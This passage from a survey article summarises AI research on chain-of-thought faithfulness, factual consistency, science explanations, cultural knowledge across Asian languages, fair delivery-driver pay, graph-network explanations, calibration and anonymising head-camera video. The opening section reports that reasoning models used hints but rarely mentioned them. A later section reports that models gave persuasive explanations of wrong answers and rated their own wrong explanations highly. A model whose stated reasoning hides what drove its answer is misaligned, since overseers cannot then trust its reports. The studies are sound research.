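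The form of the reasoning steps may also matter, apart from their content. In *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On school maths problems, accuracy was higher when the output more closely followed a standard pattern of reasoning, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.92. They varied the pattern by using prompts written for other tasks, such as questions about sports. But a prompt that suits arithmetic should improve both the pattern and the answers, so the correlation does not prove that following the pattern improves accuracy.

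Most of these models are very small by the standards of late 2026, and companies now train their leading models to reason at length, which may change the results. In Jia and Mu's tests, a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was less likely than the other two to carry a planted error through to its answer. But Jia and Mu also cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that had relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue in a 2026 paper, which Dura and colleagues discuss, that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the rest of the reasoning false. Even so, a reader would not learn from that reasoning that the model had used the hint.

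### Getting the order of events right

People who use a language model to look up facts need its answers to be correct and to stay correct when they reword the question. *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models* (Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tests both on facts about what came immediately before or after something else. A typical item asks the model to complete a sentence saying that Linkin Park released *Meteora* immediately after another album, with *Hybrid Theory* as the expected answer. The dataset has 10,144 such items on 66 subjects, from films to satellites, with eight wordings for each direction in time.

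The researchers scored correctness, consistency across different wordings, and a strict combination of the two that gives credit only if every wording produces the same answer. In 2024, the six open models they tested scored between 1% and 4% on correctness and below 1.5% on the combined measure. GPT-J, an older open model, gave matching answers 65% of the time but was right only 4% of the time, so consistency alone is weak evidence that a model's answers are reliable. On a sample of 100 items, GPT-4 got 36% right and Claude 3 Opus got 20%.

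These scores are out of date, and the lowest ones were partly due to the format. "Released immediately after" could reasonably continue with "a long tour", and nothing in the prompt given to open models indicated that the researchers wanted an album. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness by 7 points, to about 8%.

The team also trained this model to do better. It practised completing the sentences and, as a separate task, judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. Reinforcement learning then rewarded success at both:

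R = 0.34 × (1 if the completion is correct) + 0.66 × (1 if the judgement about meaning is correct)

On subjects it had not seen in training, the combined score rose to 4.3%, from 2.3% with the best earlier method. The paper reports this as a 90% improvement, which is accurate but makes a gain of two percentage points sound large. In one example, the models were asked in eight different wordings which film won the Oscar for best picture after *The Departed*. The model trained with the earlier method gave the right answer, *No Country for Old Men*, once, while the model trained with the new method gave it six times.

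### Explaining science and admitting ignorance

Bajpai (a different Bajpai), Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) asked in *Can LLMs replace Neil deGrasse Tyson?* whether models could be trusted to explain difficult science. Their test has 742 yes-or-no questions, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Of these, 510 have known answers and 232 are open problems, where the model should recognise that nobody knows the answer.

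GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, got 75% of the settled questions right but recognised only 43% of the open ones. Llama-2 70B had the best score on open problems, 61%, but this was largely luck. When the researchers asked ten times with more randomness and took the most common answer, its score dropped to 23%, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed at about 44%. GPT-4 Turbo's scores on the settled questions need some caution because it generated them from Wikipedia summaries, though the researchers then checked the questions. Open problems can later be solved, so anyone who reuses the test has to check the list first.

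The researchers next had GPT-4 Turbo rate its own explanations from 1 to 5. This did little to catch errors, because the model often gave full marks for factual accuracy to wrong explanations as well as right ones. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was slightly better at telling them apart.

People did better, but not well enough. Eight evaluators, two for each of four subjects, rated how convincing the explanations were, and all had at least a graduate degree in their subject. They generally rated correct explanations higher, but they also gave a considerable share of the wrong ones scores above 3. The evaluators were all men in their early twenties, and the group is too small to estimate how easily experts are fooled. But most people who ask a chatbot about science know less than these evaluators did. The finding may also still hold when the 2024 scores are out of date, because a better model makes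 fewer mistakes but may well explain the remaining ones more persuasively.

### Cultural knowledge in ten languages

The newest of the three evaluations covers eight Asian countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. Researchers in Singapore led it, and IIT Delhi was one of eleven partner institutions. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) first described it in a preprint, *MMA-ASIA*, and it appeared at the 2026 ACL conference as *MMAC*. It has 27,000 multiple-choice questions in ten languages, written by people who had lived in the relevant country for more than ten years. Many ask the same thing in text, with a picture and in speech, so a researcher can tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or just cannot use it when the question takes a particular form.

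In the preprint, nearly all models scored below 80% and most below 50%. They did best on South Korea and Vietnam, less well on China and India, and worst on Mongolia. For places whose languages have little text online, models often did better when the questions were in English, but they sometimes did better on Chinese and Japanese questions in the original language. The India questions are only in Hindi and English, which leaves out most of the country's languages.

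The same model often answered a question differently when the language changed. On average, answers matched across languages 48% of the time. For Singapore, no model gave the same answer in all four official languages on more than 45% of the questions. An Indian or Singaporean user could get a different account of their own culture just by switching languages. Some models also did better when the speaker had a local accent, apparently because the accent was a clue to the country. Masud and colleagues had similarly found that mentioning a place changed a model's hate speech labels.

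Pictures also caused errors. One question required the model to name the master of Erlang Shen, a Chinese deity shown in a picture. The model focused on the main figure and missed the dog in the corner that identifies him. In other cases it recognised the person but invented facts. For 50 of these questions, the researchers had the model describe the picture in words and then removed the picture, which corrected 19 of the answers.

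Zheng and colleagues took 232 questions that Claude Sonnet 4 had answered incorrectly and broke each into smaller ones. The model failed at least one of the smaller questions in 62% of cases, but in 35% it answered all of them correctly and then got the original question right. This suggests that the model often had the facts but did not combine them, although the smaller questions also hinted at which facts mattered.

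The models also had to explain their answers. For the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 5% and 20% of the correct answers came with an explanation that left out or contradicted the knowledge the question required. The models may have reached some of these answers by lucky guesses or elimination, which multiple choice makes easy. In other cases, they may have had the right knowledge but explained it badly. Scoring only the chosen option would credit the models with cultural knowledge in all of these cases.

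## Fairness, explanation, robustness and privacy beyond language models

Yardi School faculty outside LCS2 have studied similar problems in AI systems that don't produce text. Sayan Ranu has worked on fair pay for delivery drivers and on explaining graph neural networks. Chetan Arora, now the school's head, has worked on image classifiers that assign too much confidence to their predictions and on wearable cameras that reveal who is wearing them. Of the papers below, only Ranu's from 2024 and 2025 list the school as an affiliation.

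### Fair pay for food delivery drivers

An app that assigns orders purely for speed tends to pick drivers who are already near the restaurant. Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *FairFoody*, ran a speed-first algorithm called FoodMatch on six days of orders from a delivery company in three Indian cities, and the drivers' simulated incomes were very unequal. Location was the main factor. Differences in working hours didn't explain the inequality, and the time of day explained little of it. In one city, the top quarter of earners worked mostly in the west, where there were more orders, and the bottom quarter mostly in the east. Although the study didn't use pay records, its results fit what drivers told the labour research group Fairwork about getting no orders outside their own zone.

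The team, which included Ranu and Abhijnan Chakraborty (then still in Delhi), wanted income to be proportional to the time a driver is logged in. They considered always giving the next order to the lowest earner, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls, but this would ignore how long each person works. They defined a driver's income rate as

income rate = (w₁ × driving time + w₂ × waiting time at restaurants) / time logged in

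with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.8 in the experiments. Every three minutes, FairFoody scores the possible pairings of drivers and new orders. The score is the income rate the driver would have after the delivery, minus the lowest current rate of any driver. The algorithm chooses the pairings with the lowest total score, which steers work towards people who have earned little. To protect customers, it excludes drivers who are much farther away than the nearest one.

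In an example with invented numbers, Asha and Bilal have both been logged in for 100 minutes. Asha, who waits near a row of restaurants, has earned Rs 60, and Bilal has earned Rs 20. Driving pays Rs 1 a minute and waiting pays Rs 0.80. A new order will be ready in 10 minutes, and the customer lives 10 minutes from the restaurant. Asha is 6 minutes from the restaurant and Bilal is 11 minutes away.

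| | Asha delivers | Bilal delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's wait | 20 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Driving time | 16 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Asha's income rate afterwards | Rs 0.66 a minute | Rs 0.50 a minute |
| Bilal's income rate afterwards | Rs 0.17 a minute | Rs 0.34 a minute |
| Score of the pairing | 0.46 | 0.14 |

A speed-only rule picks Asha, while FairFoody picks Bilal, provided it allows drivers up to twice as far away as the nearest. The customer waits only a minute longer because the kitchen needs 10 minutes anyway.

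The simulations showed the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything. The coefficient fell from 0.51–0.56 under FoodMatch to 0.035–0.047 under FairFoody, while the average delivery took only 6 to 12 seconds longer. The busiest drivers received fewer orders under FairFoody. In the city with the most orders, the number received over the six days fell from 264 to 115 for a driver at the 95th percentile and rose from 33 to 61 for the median driver.

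*Gigs with Guarantees* (Nair, Yadav and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same group, found that FairFoody also made drivers work roughly 30–40% longer to deliver the same orders. Bilal's five extra minutes of driving in the example illustrate this. In the researchers' model, drivers are paid for the extra work, but they note that real drivers typically get a small fee per order. Under that system, a driver sent farther away would earn no more and would have to buy the extra fuel.

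Their alternative, Work4Food, guarantees each driver a minimum income for the time logged in. The platform promises work for a certain share of that time and pays for any shortfall. Suppose the share is a quarter and the minimum wage is Rs 80 per logged-in hour (again, invented numbers). The platform must then pay Rs 320 per hour of actual work. A driver who logs in for eight hours is guaranteed two hours' pay, or Rs 640. If the driver gets only an hour and a half of work, they earn Rs 480 from deliveries and the platform adds Rs 160. Orders tend to go to drivers below their guarantee, because the platform would have to pay them anyway.

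Nair and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the cheapest share to promise is the share of logged-in time for which there is actually work. If the platform promises less, it must set a higher hourly rate to reach the minimum wage. If it promises more, the cost stays the same, but some drivers end up working much harder than others for equal pay. The results for the city with the most orders were:

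| | FoodMatch | FairFoody | Work4Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of income per logged-in hour | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Average delivery time | 15.9 minutes | 16.1 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| Average work per driver | 2.31 hours | 3.26 hours | 2.19 hours |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | 245 tonnes | 364 tonnes | 239 tonnes |

Work4Food is the better proposal. It achieves nearly the same equality as FairFoody without the extra driving, and customers wait less than a minute longer than under FoodMatch. In this city, it cost the platform about 6% more than FoodMatch without a guarantee.

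One version saves money by turning drivers away when the software predicts too little work for them, which cuts top-ups by up to 70%. This is much less attractive for those drivers, since Fairwork found that most delivery workers in developing countries depend on these platforms full time. The simulations replayed recorded orders and log-ins, so they can't show whether guaranteed pay would attract more drivers and make the guarantee harder to afford.

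### Explaining graph neural networks

A graph is a set of items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network repeatedly updates its description of each item using the descriptions of the items linked to it, then makes a prediction, for example that a molecule causes mutations. A factual explanation is the smallest part of the graph that gives the same prediction by itself, and a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph that would reverse the prediction.

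Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, tested seven programs that produce factual explanations and four that produce counterfactual ones. To test whether a factual explanation was faithful, they gave the network only the explanation and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. They also removed the explanation and checked whether the prediction changed. To test stability, they produced a second explanation after a change that shouldn't matter much, such as a different random starting point, and calculated

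stability = links in both explanations / links in either explanation

A popular program, GNNExplainer, did badly on this test. On a dataset of film collaborations, its stability between random starts was about 0.18, so two ten-link explanations of the same prediction shared only about three links. The explanations still reproduced the prediction about equally well, which suggests that many different explanations work. A user who sees only one could easily mistake it for the whole reason. The most stable program overall, RCExplainer, scored 0.70 to 0.97 across six datasets, but its explanations also changed considerably when the researchers switched to a different type of graph neural network.

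Programs that look for counterfactual explanations, which are changes to an input that reverse a model's prediction, often failed to find any. On a dataset of molecules tested against HIV, RCExplainer found none for 91% of the molecules. Another program, CLEAR, failed on 84%, and when it succeeded it made about 165 changes on average. The molecules in this dataset have only about 16 bonds each, so the result was practically a new molecule. Many of the proposed changes were also chemically implausible. Molecules are normally connected in one piece, and on one dataset the researchers expected about 207 connected results from a third program, CF², but got none.

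The wrong explanation can also get a better score on the usual measures. One molecule in the study causes mutations because of a nitro group (a nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) attached to a ring of carbon atoms. RCExplainer reversed the prediction with one change and CF² with three, so RCExplainer scored better on size. Chemists preferred CF² because it removed the whole nitro group.

Kosan and colleagues also retrained the network on graphs with the explanation removed, and it stayed nearly as accurate. They took this as evidence that explanations miss much of the real cause. The inference is weak because the retrained network may have learned to use clues that the original ignored. The instability and the impossible molecules are stronger reasons to distrust the explanations.

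Ranu's group has since moved from explaining single predictions to describing a network's behaviour as a whole. *GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues) turns a network's predictions into a logical rule, such as "pattern A and not pattern B". A graph of 20 atoms can contain more than a million sub-patterns, but the network processes only each atom and its surroundings, so GraphTrail needs only 20 patterns, one for each atom. It estimates how much each pattern contributes by measuring the network's performance with and without it, in many combinations with other patterns. It then searches for a short rule that uses the most important patterns and matches the network's predictions.

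An earlier program built its rules from explanations of single predictions, and the rules changed with the choice of training examples. GraphTrail aimed to fix this but seems to have succeeded only partly. In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran GraphTrail and found that its rules still depended on chance, and that a rule could match the network's predictions while being trivial or making no sense in its field. They were promoting a rival method, but they consulted GraphTrail's creators about the tests.

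The group's *GnnXemplar* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses plain-English rules to explain how a graph neural network classifies items in a large graph, such as users of a website. It first picks items that are typical of each class in the neural network's internal representation. A language model then writes a small program to separate items like these from the rest, revises it based on where it disagrees with the neural network, and translates it into English. On eight datasets, the rules agreed with the neural network on 78% to 93% of test items. Three older methods either produced no usable rule or reached at most 56%.

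In one case, the most useful rule looked wrong. Inactive users of a question-and-answer site were mostly linked to active ones, but the rule for "inactive" was based on links to other inactive users. The network had learned this mistake, probably because most users in the data were active and linked to people like themselves. Its accuracy figures showed that it often misclassified inactive users, and the rule helped to explain why. This is better evidence that the rules are useful than the accompanying survey, in which 60 people preferred text to diagrams in 200 of 300 comparisons, because people can prefer an explanation without understanding the network any better. The rules also describe only which predictions the network makes, not the internal steps that produce them, which researchers tried to trace in the chain-of-thought study of Llama-2.

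### Image classifiers that are too sure of themselves

The school's vision researchers want models to hand over to a human operator when their confidence is low, which works only if a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a driving system acts alone whenever it is at least 95% confident. If its confidence is well calibrated, no more than about one in 20 of those decisions will be wrong. If it is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, up to one in five will be wrong, and the system won't have asked the driver to step in.

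Ordinary training encourages overconfidence, because it tells the model that each image is 100% one thing and 0% everything else. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, a paper with Arora as senior researcher, add a penalty called MDCA. For each small batch of training images, it is

MDCA = (1/K) Σⱼ | (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ[j] − (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ[j] |

Here K is the number of classes and N the number of images in the batch. The model gives image i a probability sᵢ[j] of belonging to class j, and qᵢ[j] is 1 if it really does and 0 if not. If 20 of 100 images show a pedestrian but the model gives "pedestrian" an average probability of 12%, that class contributes |0.12 − 0.20| = 0.08 to the sum. Training then minimises

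total loss = ordinary classification loss + β × MDCA

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier measures of calibration sorted predictions into bands of confidence, which made them hard to use in training. MDCA changes smoothly enough for the training algorithm to follow, and it covers every class, not only the model's first choice.

The MDCA penalty can be zero even when every prediction is wrong. If a model labels five cats as dogs and five dogs as cats, all with full confidence, the averages still match. MDCA therefore needs the ordinary loss to penalize individual mistakes. It worked best with focal loss, which puts less weight on images the model already classifies correctly with high confidence.

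The main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one model's calibration error was 4.25% with ordinary training, 1.76% with focal loss and 0.93% with focal loss and MDCA. Most of the improvement came from focal loss, an existing method. On chest X-rays, the combination did no better than ordinary training on this measure (4.81% against 4.78%), although it improved calibration across all classes.

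The results on unfamiliar images matter most for handing over control. When models were tested on images in a style they hadn't been trained on, such as sketches or cartoons, the average calibration error was 19.7%, compared with 24.2% for a leading earlier method. With errors that large, a 95% confidence threshold would still be a poor guide to accuracy. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to choose which decisions to pass to a person.

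### Hiding who is wearing a camera

Video from a head-worn camera can identify its wearer, even though it almost never shows their face and people may assume that sharing it is anonymous. The picture moves as the wearer walks, and people walk in recognisably different ways. Thapar and colleagues (2020), in *Is Sharing of Egocentric Video Giving Away Your Biometric Signature?*, identified wearers with more than 84% accuracy from this motion alone. They also matched it to the gait of people in surveillance-style video, which could reveal the wearer's face.

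Thapar, Nigam and Arora, in *Anonymizing Egocentric Videos*, developed a defence. Arora was the only one of the three at IIT Delhi, and the other two were at IIT Mandi. The method has four steps:

1. Software estimates how the camera rotates between frames, in clips of 16 frames.
2. A neural network learns to recognise wearers from these rotations.
3. The researchers take a video of someone else and trace back through the network to find the rotations that gave that person away.
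4. They shrink these rotations and apply them to the video they want to protect, by slightly warping each frame after the first in every clip.

The altered video mixes two people's movements, much as a blended image mixes two faces, and the changes are too small to notice. Random rotations were less successful because they visibly distorted the picture and did little to prevent recognition.

On a dataset of people cooking, the method cut the accuracy of an existing recognition system from 66.3% to 13.4%. The accuracy of software for recognising the wearer's activity fell only from 89.6% to 87.4%, so the videos remained useful for research. The team also built a stronger recognition system, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to 12%. An attacker who knew the method might still do better by training on altered videos.

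Motion is only one of the things that can identify a wearer. *EgoPrivacy* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later test, covers seven kinds of private information that software might infer from first-person video, including the wearer's identity and age. Small rotations also leave everything in the picture visible, such as a letter on the table or the people nearby. *EgoVeil* (2026), a newer project from outside IIT Delhi, addresses that problem. Its researchers had ten people record their daily lives with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses and mark what they would want to obscure. Someone sharing such a video would need to disguise their motion and also obscure private details in the picture.
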